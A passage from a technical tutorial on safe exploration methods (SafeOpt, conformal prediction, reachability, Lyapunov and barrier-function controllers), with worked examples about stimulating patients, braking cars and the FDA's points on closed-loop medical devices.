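Both terms increase with $\rho$, and $\rho$ increases with the length-scale. The best fit is therefore an infinite length-scale, which means the margin of tolerance is the same at every current. With a scaling factor of 2, the lower bound would then be about 1.35 points everywhere, and the algorithm would certify every current on the list.

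Most programs set an upper limit on the length-scale. If the limit is 5 mA, the program sets the length-scale to 5 mA, and the highest certified current rises from about 1.95 mA (with the original length-scale of 1 mA) to about 4.5 mA, even though the only evidence is that two neighbouring currents feel alike to the patient.

Safe trials tend to make this error more likely, just as they can distort an estimate of the norm. A calibration test on the same trials would not reveal it, since a nearly constant function predicts them very well. Fixing the kernel before the run avoids this, as does allowing refitting only to shorten the length-scale, but neither makes the original choice correct.

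### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces intervals with a guaranteed coverage without assuming a kernel, a norm limit or a bell curve. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a lower bound on the patient's score:

1. Divide the existing data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit any model to the training set.
3. For each trial in the calibration set, subtract the observed score from the predicted one. A large positive error means that the model was too optimistic.
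4. Sort the errors. With 99 of them and a target of 95%, take the 95th smallest.
5. Subtract this error from the prediction for the next trial.

The result is a lower bound that the next score will meet with probability at least 95%, provided the next trial is exchangeable with the 99 in the calibration set, meaning that every order of the 100 trials is equally likely. The next trial's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model has large errors and produces a low bound.

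With $n$ calibration trials and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the user takes the error in position $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. A 99% bound requires at least 99 calibration trials, which is a lot for one patient.

The conformal guarantee is again an average over trials. The bounds could fail at all 50 of the strongest currents in the earlier example and still have 95% coverage. Exploration also breaks exchangeability, because the algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next trial. Prinster and colleagues point out that conformal guarantees for a fixed policy no longer hold if someone uses the intervals to choose the policy.

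Successive states of a moving system are not exchangeable either, as *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes. One solution is to treat a whole run as a single data point. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) bounds the model error over a finite time in this way. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds how far a real trajectory departs from the planned one. Its guarantee covers a distribution of planning problems, so it may not hold for a new kind of problem.

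### Widening the bounds after an error

Online conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It widens the bounds after each error and narrows them again when errors are rare. This controls the share of errors over time, however the data are generated.

Zhang and colleagues combined this idea with SafeOpt. The user chooses the number of trials $T$ and a tolerated violation rate $\alpha$, for instance 10%. The algorithm keeps a running number $\Delta_t$, the excess violation rate, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial. In the simpler version, which assumes that the user observes the constraint value without noise, each round has four steps:

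1. The algorithm converts $\Delta_t$ into a scaling factor $\beta_t$. Values of zero or less give $\beta_t = 0$, and values of 1 or more give an infinite $\beta_t$.
2. It computes the safe set with this factor, using the rule without a Lipschitz constant.
3. It chooses a setting by SafeOpt's rules, and the user runs the trial.
4. It updates the excess, with $e_t = 1$ for a violation and $e_t = 0$ for a safe trial:

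$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(e_t - a)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $a$ is an internal target that is stricter than $\alpha$:

$$a = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right)$$

When the excess $\Delta_t$ is between 0 and 1, $\beta_t$ is chosen so that a fraction $\Delta_t$ of a normal distribution lies within $\beta_t$ standard deviations of its mean. For example, $\beta_t$ is 0.67 when $\Delta_t$ is 0.5, 1.64 when it is 0.9, and 2.58 when it is 0.99.

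The theorem states that the share of violations in the whole run is at most $\alpha$. In the noiseless case this holds with certainty, with no failure probability $\delta$. The proof relies on the scaling factor becoming infinite when the excess reaches 1. Every setting outside the starting set then loses its certificate, so the next trial is safe by assumption and the excess falls. The excess can therefore never rise above $1 + \eta(1-a)$, the highest value it could reach after a violation at an excess just below 1. Since the excess grows with the number of violations, this bound also limits that number, and the formula for $a$ makes the limit $T\alpha$.

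For example, with 20 trials, a tolerated rate of 10%, $\eta = 2$ and a starting excess of zero, the internal target is about 2.6%. A violation raises the excess by 1.95, while a safe trial lowers it by 0.05. After the first violation, the excess stays at 1 or above until the last trial, so the algorithm repeats settings from the starting set for the rest of the run. It allows one violation, although the user would have tolerated two.

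Before that violation, however, $\beta_t$ is zero, so the algorithm certifies every setting whose predicted mean is at least zero, however uncertain the prediction is. For the patient with a single score of 1.5 at 1 mA, the mean is positive at every current, so the algorithm would certify all of them. A starting excess of 0.99 gives an initial factor of 2.58, but each safe trial lowers the factor and lets the algorithm certify riskier settings. With the same $\alpha$, $T$ and $\eta$, the factor would fall to about 1.6 after one safe trial and to zero after ten.

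Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every $\alpha$ above zero, but the proof works only if $a$ is not negative, which requires

$$T\alpha \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}$$

One violation in 20 trials is a violation rate of 5%, which exceeds a tolerated rate of 1%, and a finite scaling factor cannot rule out that violation. With $\eta = 2$ and a starting excess of zero, a user who wants a 1% rate has to plan at least 150 trials. The limit applies only to the completed run, so if the first trial is a violation and the clinician stops there, the violation rate is 100%.

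Zhang and colleagues' guarantee makes no assumption about the smoothness of the constraint function, and the user doesn't need to supply a bound on its norm. They describe the guarantee as free of assumptions about that function, but it still requires a safe starting set, because the algorithm returns to that set after violations, and someone has to detect each violation.

With noisy readings, a violation can look like a safe trial. The second version of the algorithm therefore counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is at least some margin above zero. It chooses the margin so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no violation in the whole run goes unnoticed. For 25 trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and Gaussian noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. The guarantee then becomes

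$$P\big[\,\text{violation rate} \le \alpha\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The user has to know how often the noise exceeds a given size, or estimate it from separate noise measurements. Safe settings near the threshold will often count as violations, which makes the algorithm more cautious than necessary.

### Experiments with a wrong kernel

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt on an artificial constraint function with a known norm of 1.69. They gave both algorithms a kernel whose length-scale was three times too long (2.7 instead of 0.9) and averaged the results over 1,000 experiments.

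In runs of 50 trials with a tolerated violation rate of 30%, SafeOpt exceeded that rate for much of the run, even with the norm value that would have been right for the correct kernel. The new method stayed below 30% throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible result by trial 20, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt by trial 25.

In shorter runs of 20 trials, the tolerated violation rate was 10%. When SafeOpt's assumptions held, meaning the kernel was correct and the norm limit was large enough, it had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value, only slightly below the new method's 84.5%. When either the kernel or the norm limit was wrong, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 10%, while the new method's stayed at or below 10%.

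With noise and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the requirement only when the noise was strong. Strong noise widens SafeOpt's bounds, which partly compensates for the wrong length-scale. The new method met the requirement at every noise level.

Two further tests used more realistic problems. One recommended 100 films to each of 10 users and counted any rating below 4 out of 5 as a violation. Nobody knew the norm of the users' tastes, so the researchers set SafeOpt's bound on it to 3. SafeOpt recommended films that the users disliked, while the new method kept the share of such films within each chosen limit. The other test tuned the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reaction over 50 trials, with similar results.

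The comparison is not quite even, because SafeOpt aims for no violations, whereas a tolerated rate of 30% permits 15 unsafe trials out of 50. The experiments show that the new method meets its guarantee when the kernel is wrong, but that guarantee is weaker than the one SafeOpt aims for.

### Later methods

In some applications, nobody can observe the constraint value directly. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) considers a trial of a new blood-pressure drug that must not do noticeably worse than the standard treatment. Each patient receives only one of the two, so the trial never shows how that patient would have responded to the other.

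Their method uses split conformal prediction, with data from earlier patients, to calculate an upper bound on how well the standard treatment would have worked. It compares the new drug's result with this bound and passes the difference to the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. Since the bound can be too low with probability $\epsilon$, the method reduces the tolerated violation rate to

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

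For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this leaves about 4%. With four estimated quantities at 1% each, only about 1% remains. If the earlier patients came from a hospital with a younger population, the method reweights their data by age, but the guarantee then depends on the weights being correct.

In tests on a chemical simulator and film ratings, the method kept violations below the tolerated rate. It was also cautious, and many of the violations it counted were not real. When the requirement was strict, it often fell back on the standard treatment. Avery and colleagues claim in their theorem that each trial is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but the result they take from Zhang and colleagues limits only the average over a run, which is a weaker guarantee.

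Prinster and colleagues address the selection effect by combining a safe policy with a new policy that may give better results. Their method limits how much more likely the combined policy is than the safe policy to choose any given action. A low limit keeps the combined policy close to the safe one, and a high limit lets it follow the new one almost completely.

To set the limit, the method starts with the most cautious value and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the old data, as in the example with two currents, and adds a pessimistic allowance for the next trial. It stops before the first value at which the estimated risk exceeds $\alpha$, so it cannot choose a bold policy that looks safe by luck if a more cautious one has already failed. The theorem bounds the expected loss by $\alpha$ plus a term that depends on how much the chosen limit would change if one data point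 were different.

The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. On three data sets with artificial constraints, the method kept the violation rate at the target of 20% while a model learned from the data points it selected. In the task with sequences of symbols, limiting the violation rate to a value above 60% led to slightly better final results than setting no limit, probably because the program wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

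Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data. It is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case.

### When a violation rate is acceptable

Tolerating a set rate of violations makes sense when violations do little harm, are easy to see and are about equally bad. Examples are a failed chemical trial that wastes only time and material, or a bad film recommendation. In such cases, accepting a few violations may be better than relying on a norm bound that nobody can justify.

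If 1,000 patients each have 20 trials with a tolerated violation rate of 10%, the guarantee permits 2,000 violations. If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt limits the same group to an average of 10 failed runs at $\delta = 0.01$, as calculated earlier. The violation rate also does not measure severity. A score slightly below zero counts as much as an injury, and the permitted violations could all happen to the same patient in quick succession if that patient's run is long enough.

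Hidden or delayed harm is also a problem. If a patient reports only half of the painful trials, the algorithm measures half the true rate and may allow about twice as many violations as intended. If damage appears only weeks later, the algorithm cannot adjust the scaling factor for it during the run.

Zhang and colleagues mention drug trials with patients as a possible application, where the aim would be to limit how many molecules cause side effects. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. If a violation means mild, temporary discomfort, a patient might accept a small rate of violations to make the search faster. If it means irreversible injury, even one is too many, and a method that becomes cautious only after the first violation offers no protection against it.

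## From safe settings to safe trajectories

A moving machine can satisfy its constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later, like the vehicle that was inside its lane but could no longer turn back in time. A controller that is still learning how the machine responds may discover such a danger too late to avoid it.

A car on a straight track is moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 40 m away. Its distance to the wall must stay above zero, a constraint it easily satisfies at this moment. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops within $v^2/(2b)$. The controller's model estimates full braking at 6 m/s², so the car would stop in about 33 m, almost 7 m short of the wall. But the lower confidence bound on the braking rate is 4 m/s². At that rate the car needs 50 m to stop, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

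If the true braking rate is the lower bound, the last chance to brake in time was half a second ago, when the car was 50 m from the wall. The constraint value alone would not have shown this. To be safe at every braking rate within the bounds, a car 40 m from the wall must go no faster than 17.9 m/s.

### Invariant sets

The car example involves three sets of states that are easy to confuse:

- The permitted set contains every state that satisfies the constraint now. For the car, this means any speed at any positive distance from the wall.
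- An invariant set contains states from which some available control keeps the system in the set for all later time. For the car, the states with $v^2/8 \le d$ form such a set, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and the braking rate is at least 4 m/s².
- A region of attraction belongs to one particular controller and one goal state. From any state in the region, that controller keeps the system in the region and eventually brings it to the goal.

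We can check that the car's set is invariant. Let $m = d - v^2/8$ be the distance left over after a full stop at 4 m/s². While the car brakes at its true rate $a$, $m$ changes at the rate $v(a/4 - 1)$, which is never negative if $a$ is at least 4. So a car that starts with a positive margin can keep it positive by braking.

An invariant set or a region of attraction guarantees safety only if it lies entirely within the permitted set. In a model that leaves out the wall, a controller that aims to park a car 1 m from it might overshoot past the wall before settling, and this would still count as reaching the goal. An invariant set doesn't even guarantee that the system reaches a goal, since a car parked elsewhere can stay in one forever.

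The certified set grows as the model improves. If test braking raised the lower bound from 4 to 5 m/s², the car at 20 m/s and 40 m would be exactly on the edge of the set. The problem is how to do the test braking, and any other exploration, without leaving the set certified under the current bounds.

### Reachable sets and an online check

One way to compute an invariant set is to treat the unknown part of the dynamics as an opponent. Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume that an engineer knows how the controls act and knows part of the remaining dynamics:

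$$\dot x = h(x) + G(x)\,u + r(x)$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $u$ is the control, $h$ and $G$ are known, and $r$ is an unknown remainder such as air drag. The method works as follows:

1. While the machine runs, a computer subtracts the rate of change that the known part predicts from the one it observes. The differences are noisy measurements of $r(x)$.
2. A Gaussian process fitted to these measurements gives a band for $r(x)$ at every state, for instance the mean plus or minus two standard deviations.
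3. The computer calculates a safety value $V(x)$. This is the smallest distance to the limits that will ever occur if the controller always acts as well as possible and the remainder always takes the worst value in its band.
4. The states where $V(x)$ is at least zero form the safe set.
5. Where $V(x)$ is positive, the learner may do whatever it likes. At the border, where $V(x)$ is zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the best action from step 3.
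6. After a batch of new data, the computer repeats the calculation.

For the car, $V$ is the margin $d - v^2/8$, so it is −10 m in the opening example. A learner driving the car could accelerate and coast freely until the margin reached zero, and then the brakes would come on fully.

The bounds on the remainder only need to hold on the border of the safe set, because the system has to cross that border to leave. The same is true of every smaller set of the form $V(x) \ge c$, with $c > 0$, because each is also invariant under the model. Akametalu and colleagues use this fact to protect the machine when measurements contradict the model.

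Their check compares each new measurement of the remainder with its band. For a single quantity, the reliability margin is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|\text{measured value} - \text{centre of the band}|}{\text{half the width of the band}}$$

$\lambda$ is 1 at the centre of the band, 0 at the edge and negative outside. When $\lambda$ falls to a chosen threshold, the controller shrinks the safe set to the states whose safety value is at least as high as the current state's and immediately applies the safe action.

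Suppose the car's band for full braking runs from 4 to 8 m/s² and a reading is 4.2 m/s². Then $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the threshold is also 0.1 and the car has a margin of 6 m at that moment, it must keep a margin of at least 6 m from then on. Under the theorem, the car stays safe if the bounds hold all along the border $V(x) = c$ for at least one value of $c$ between 0 and 6. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the bounds fail on a few patches of road. If the road is icy all the way to the wall, there may be no such border, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

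The check sometimes triggers even when the model is correct. With a threshold of 0.1 and a band of two standard deviations, the controller reacts when the remainder is at least 1.8 standard deviations from its mean, which happens at about 7% of states if the Gaussian model is right. The safe set then stays smaller until the next model update.

Akametalu and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor. Cameras tracked its altitude, which had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m. The 60-second reference path deliberately led towards the floor and the ceiling. On the first flight the controller used wide, cautious bounds, and the measurements agreed with them. The Gaussian process fitted to these data was too optimistic in places, so the second flight began with a safe set that was too large. After five seconds a measurement came close to the edge of its band, so the controller shrank the set,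 and it did so several more times before the flight ended. The quadrotor finished safely, and the new data gave a third set that lay between the first two.

Another experiment began with a band ten times narrower than the cautious one, which made the model wrong everywhere. The lower limit was now 0.2 m, the height at which the quadrotor touches the ground. Without the online check, the quadrotor left its certified set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, the controller detected the mismatch immediately and steered the quadrotor towards the state with the highest safety value until it could compute a new model.

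The theorem does not cover that retreat, because its condition on the bounds did not hold. The flight shows that retreating was a good reaction for this machine. The two collisions were real, but the researchers provoked them by using a deliberately poor model, so the collisions don't show how often a quadrotor with a carefully prepared model would crash.

The method also has practical limits. The controller must measure the whole state and estimate its rate of change. The amount of computation needed to calculate $V$ on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the quadrotor's model had only three: altitude, vertical speed and rotor speed. Akametalu and colleagues also refit the kernel by maximum likelihood after each batch, which has the risks described earlier. The online check partly protects against them.

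A learner that ignores the safe set can waste much of its time at the set's border, where the safety controller overrules it. In a simulated task, adding a term to the learner's cost function that rises steeply near the border helped it swing up a pendulum on a moving cart sooner, and the safety controller intervened less often.

### Certifying a region of attraction

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as staying within the goal's region of attraction, from which the system can always return to the goal. The paper uses a Lyapunov function $W(x)$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good candidate. If every step of the controller reduces $W$ at all states with $W(x) \le c$ other than the goal, a system that starts in this set never leaves it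 and ends up at the goal.

The set of states with $W(x) \le c$ is called a level set. If the whole level set lies within the limits, a system that starts in the level set stays within the limits. The water-tank proof by Tonini and colleagues is missing this step.

A small example shows how the model's uncertainty limits the certified region. Let $x$ be a deviation from the goal and let $W(x) = x^2$. The model predicts that the next deviation will be $0.8x$, with an error of at most $0.1x^2$. The error bound grows with distance from the goal because most of the data come from near it. In the worst case, a positive deviation $x$ becomes $0.8x + 0.1x^2$, so $W$ decreases only if $x$ is below 2. If more data halve the error bound, the certified region extends to 4.

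A real state has several coordinates, and a computer cannot check infinitely many states. So the method checks a grid of points and leaves a safety margin for the gaps. At each grid point $x$ in the level set, with the control $u$ that the controller would choose there, it requires

$$W(\mu(x,u)) + L_W\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < W(x) - L_\Delta\,\tau$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mu(x,u)$ is the predicted next state and $\sigma(x,u)$ is its uncertainty.
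- $L_W$ limits how fast $W$ can change with the state.
- $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.
- $L_\Delta$ limits how fast the change in $W$ over one step can vary between grid points.

The left side is an upper bound on $W$ after the step. Very close to the goal, $W$ is smaller than the margin $L_\Delta\tau$, so the test fails there for any model. The method instead assumes that a starting controller is safe in a small region around the goal.

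To learn more, the algorithm chooses a state in the certified level set and a control to try there. The control may increase $W$ for one step, as long as the upper bound on the new value is at most $c$. The certified controller can then bring the system back. The algorithm prioritizes trials with the most uncertain outcomes. After each trial, it updates the model, adjusts the controller and looks for a larger level set. If the new controller has a smaller certified region, the old one is still available.

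The safety result needs a Lyapunov function, limits on how fast the dynamics and the controller can change, and error bounds that hold everywhere at once. To prove that the certified region eventually becomes as large as possible, Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume a limit on the function norm and that the learner can reach every state in the region. The grid again makes the method hard to scale, because at 100 points per coordinate, two coordinates need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

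The test was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle, and the initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay within the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. The researchers set the scaling factor $\beta$ to 2. They note that this gives a high-probability condition only for each state separately.

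### Plans with a way back

A controller can avoid computing a large invariant set in advance if it plans a way back to a small one at every step. In predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, applies only the first control of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) also requires every plan to end in a region where a backup controller is known to be safe. For the car, this region could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall, with a backup controller that holds the brake.

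1. Starting from the current state, the controller computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state whenever the model's error bounds hold. From this ellipsoid it computes another for the step after, and so on for $T$ steps.
2. It accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states, all the controls are within their limits, and the last ellipsoid lies in the backup region.
3. Among the acceptable plans, it picks the one that best serves the task, such as collecting informative data, and applies the first control.
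4. If it cannot find an acceptable plan at the next step, it continues with the old one. At the end of the old plan, the backup controller takes over.

The car may accelerate for another tenth of a second only if it could still stop before the wall under every braking rate the model allows. The proof is by induction. A safe way back exists at the start, and at each step the controller either finds a new one or keeps the rest of the old one. The proof relies on the same event at every step, namely that the error bounds hold everywhere.

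The strongest assumption is that a backup region is available. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region and its controller are hard to find for general systems. They are obvious for a car, which can stop and stay parked, but not for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

### How prediction errors compound

A longer plan can reach farther from the backup region, but its last ellipsoids are larger. The uncertainty after each step includes the new error of the model and whatever the dynamics make of the uncertainty from the step before. In one dimension, if the state is uncertain by $\rho_t$ after $t$ steps, a simple version is

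$$\rho_{t+1} = A\,\rho_t + e$$

where $e$ is the error bound for one step and $A$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch or shrink a deviation. The table uses $e = 0.1$ and starts from a state known exactly.

| Steps ahead | Uncertainty for A = 1.2 | Uncertainty for A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 18.67 | 0.49 |

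A small tilt of an upright pendulum grows if nothing corrects it, as in the middle column. Koller and colleagues therefore include corrections in their plans, fixing in advance how the controller will respond if the state departs from the centre of its ellipsoid. Suitable corrections can reduce an $A$ above 1 to below 1. The motor must keep enough torque in reserve for the largest correction, so the rest of the plan cannot use all the available control.

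A model that overestimates the brakes does so at every step, so its errors add up. After 25 steps, errors of 0.1 m/s in the same direction put the speed off by 2.5 m/s. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of 0.1 m/s, they would partly cancel out and the speed would be off by about 0.5 m/s. Koller and colleagues do not assume independence, and their ellipsoids allow for the worst combination of errors.

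In tests of one- to five-step plans on a simulated pendulum, four-step plans gathered the most information. One-step plans gathered it slowly because the pendulum could hardly leave the backup region. Five-step plans did slightly worse than four-step plans because the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the backup region. As the model improved, the longer plans overtook the shorter ones, so a controller might do best to start with short plans and lengthen them later. The scaling factor was again fixed at 2 rather than set by the theorem.

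A simulated pendulum obeys the equations that the researchers wrote. If it never falls, that can confirm that the algorithm copes with the model errors they built in, such as the missing friction. It is no evidence about effects that the equations leave out, such as a worn bearing or a late sensor reading. The few quadrotor flights did include such effects.

### When no action can be certified

A safety filter is a layer between a controller and the machine that corrects unsafe actions and lets all others through. Reinforcement learning researchers often call it a shield, especially when it hands over to a separate recovery policy. A common type of filter uses a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is at least zero in the safe set. The filter picks the control closest to the desired one that satisfies

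$$\dot B(x,u) + \gamma(B(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. If $\gamma(B)=B$, for example, $B$ may fall by up to 10 per second when it is 10, but only by 1 per second when it is 1, so it never drops below zero.

With a learned model, the filter uses the lower confidence bound on $\dot B$. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, explain why this can leave it without any certified action. Suppose that each unit of braking raises $\dot B$ by an estimated 1.0, with an error of up to 0.6, and that the condition currently falls short by 1. In the worst case each unit adds only 0.4, so 2.5 units of braking are enough. If the error could be up to 1.2, each unit might lower $\dot B$ by 0.2. Braking harder then makes the worst case worse, and the filter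 cannot certify any amount. (This ignores uncertainty about how the car moves without braking.)

For a system with one control, the condition for a certified backup action is exactly that the confidence interval for the control's effect excludes zero. The data must therefore at least establish the direction of that effect. With several controls, some combination of them must meet this condition.

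A learner can lose this knowledge while everything seems to be going well. A car on an open road mostly uses the accelerator, so its data mostly cover accelerating. When it catches up with another car, the filter has to brake for the first time and may have no certified action left. In the method of Castañeda and colleagues, the controller therefore monitors the condition continuously. Just before the condition fails, the controller briefly applies the backup action, measures the response and adds it to the data, even if the other car is still far away.

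In a simulation, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s followed another travelling at 14 m/s. The required gap in metres was 1.8 times the following car's speed in m/s. That car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the other, with no data and a model that had the wrong mass and rolling resistance. With the brake tests, it kept the required gap. Without them, the filter ran out of certified actions and the car came too close, even though it had been collecting other data at regular intervals. A filter that treated the wrong model as correct also failed. The tests reduced performance somewhat because the car occasionally braked for no visible reason, but they were unnecessary when it had good data from the start.

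The proof assumes that the barrier function is valid for the true system, that a backup action exists at the start, and that the estimated effect of the controls never vanishes during the run. Nobody can check the last assumption in advance. The theorem also allows the backup action to be as large as necessary, but real brakes have a maximum. In the example with 2.5 units, a car whose brakes could provide only 2 would have no certified action either.

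### Exploring to regain a certified action

The method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) lets the filter fail and then explores to recover. It needs neither a backup controller nor a prior model of the dynamics. When no control passes the filter's test, the controller picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound on $\dot B$, since that control might help most. It applies this control for a short interval $\Delta t$, measures the result, updates the model and checks whether any control now passes. If none does, it repeats the procedure.

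With no data at all, the accelerator may look as promising as the brake, so the first attempt could make things worse. Safety therefore depends on exploration succeeding before the system uses up the small reserve the filter keeps. A car moving at 20 m/s uses up a 1 m reserve in 50 ms. If the controller might need 10 measurements, each can take at most 5 ms.

The theorem limits the number of measurements, which determines the required sampling rate. The printed condition requires the sampling interval $\Delta t$ to be greater than a certain value. This looks like a misprint, because a longer interval gives the system more time to reach the border, and Capone and colleagues explain that the sampling frequency must be high enough. Halving the assumed reserve raises the limit on the number of measurements at least fourfold and halves the time available, so the longest permitted interval shrinks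 to an eighth or less.

The method also assumes known limits on the function norm and on how fast the state can change, as well as a barrier function whose condition some control can always satisfy with a margin. The tests were simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. On a real machine, slow sensors or a delay between a command and its effect could use up the reserve before the first useful measurement arrives.

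### Exploring everything within reach

The methods so far keep a system safe, but most do not ensure that it learns enough to perform well. SafeOpt guarantees this for settings, and the Lyapunov method guarantees it if the learner can reach every state it wants to test. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems that run continuously, without resets between trials.

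Their controller considers all the dynamics consistent with the error bounds. Every plan it carries out must be safe and lead back to a known safe set under all of them. Among these plans, it looks for one that would visit a very uncertain state under at least one of the possible dynamics. If the machine reaches that state, it collects a measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the difference between the predicted and actual paths also gives information about the dynamics.

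After a finite number of updates, the controller can certify every policy that is truly safe with a margin of $\epsilon$, except those it could reach only by passing through unsafe ones. The same limitation applies to unconnected regions of safe settings. The plans may need a few extra steps to move to the right starting point within the safe set. With a further algorithm, the controller learns only as much as the task requires and comes close to the best possible performance. It must always be able to return to the safe set but does not actually have to do so, which saves time. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrate the method on car racing and on drone navigation with aerodynamic effects.

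The proof assumes a known bound on the norm of each component of the dynamics and a known bound on the noise. The margin $\epsilon$ must be at least a certain multiple of the noise bound. Bounded noise matters for every invariant set. If wind gusts are Gaussian, for example, they will eventually exceed any given strength, and no controller with limited power can guarantee that the system stays in a bounded set forever.

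Research on random dynamics therefore often provides only the weaker guarantees described earlier, which limit the risk at each moment or over a fixed number of steps. If the guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, the designer has to decide how long the machine will run before somebody checks it or restarts the calculation.

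## Why patients strain the assumptions

An engineer can run a robot arm hundreds of times, take it apart and compare it with others of the same model, while a clinician has one patient and a handful of measurements. The SafeOpt theorem applies to any system that meets its premises, so to apply it to a patient we need to know what would make each premise true of that patient.

### What the score leaves out

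The constraint function $g$ is the quantity someone chose to measure. In the stimulation example, it is the patient's estimate of their margin of tolerance, which is a proxy for harm. A current might damage tissue without hurting, especially if a spinal cord injury has left the patient with little feeling in that part of the body. Such a trial would not count as a violation, because the definition refers only to tolerance.

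Automatic devices have the same problem. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment by themselves, such as one that gives oxygen to newborns. This device needs to track the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood tests may not be possible, so it relies on a pulse oximeter. The FDA wants manufacturers to find out how well oximeter readings agree with arterial saturation across the intended patients. It also notes that oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, where an error would do the most harm.

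The theorem allows for noise that averages out, but not for a constant error. Suppose arterial saturation must stay at or above 90%, and the sensor always reads 2 percentage points too high. If the random noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of only 0.2 points. The confidence band is then narrow but centred 2 points too high, so the controller may certify a setting that gives a true saturation of 88.5%. More readings from the same sensor would not reveal the error, but a designer who knows that it never exceeds 2 points can raise the threshold to 92%.

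Delayed effects cause a different problem, because SafeOpt attributes each reading to the setting it has just tried. If a drug takes 30 minutes to act, a controller that raises the dose every 10 minutes makes three increases before the first takes effect, and the readings in the meantime look reassuring.

The constraint function also doesn't account for earlier sessions. If ten sessions at 1.5 mA are harmless but fifty cause damage, no single value of $g(1.5)$ is right for both. A designer could include the accumulated dose in the state and use the methods for trajectories, although no backup action can undo a dose already given.

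A treatment can also affect more than the quantity the device controls. FDA's examples include anaesthetics that lower blood pressure and opioids that weaken breathing. Each such effect needs its own measurement and constraint. A clinician who examines the whole patient may notice an unanticipated effect that a device with one sensor cannot detect.

A controller can hide a patient's deterioration. If the patient's lungs get worse, an oxygen device may keep the saturation steady by delivering more and more oxygen. The saturation then never crosses the threshold, so the patient monitor's alarm never sounds. For this reason, FDA recommends that devices show how much treatment they are delivering and how much they have delivered so far.

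### Where the starting set comes from

SafeOpt takes the starting set as given. For a patient, that set comes from earlier patients or from a clinician's judgement, and no theorem guarantees that it is safe for the person being treated.

Suppose 100 earlier patients all tolerated 1 mA. If they were a random sample of the population that the new patient belongs to, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of that population cannot tolerate it. This limit is three times the 1% failure probability in the theorem. To lower it to 1%, the clinic would need 299 patients who all tolerated the current. If the new patient has a different type of injury, the earlier patients may not be a suitable sample. The FDA asks manufacturers who use machine learning to explain how the patients in their development and test data represent the intended patients, and the same question applies to the patients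 whose data are used to choose a starting set.

With stimulation, the clinician can avoid much of this problem by starting close to zero current, where discomfort is very unlikely. Other treatments have no such harmless starting point. The FDA notes that a machine delivering oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen. When too much and too little of a treatment are both dangerous, there may be no setting that is safe for every patient.

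A bad first score should count as evidence that the starting set may be unsafe, but SafeOpt keeps those settings certified as safe whatever the score. A clinician whose patient cried out at 1 mA would not try that current again, and the software needs a rule that stops it from doing so.

### A patient who changes

The standard theorem assumes that $g(x)$ does not change between rounds. The FDA lists many reasons a patient's response may change, including disease progression, changes in sensitivity to the treatment, daily rhythms, other drugs, meals and changes of position. But ordinary SafeOpt gives a score from last month the same weight as one from today.

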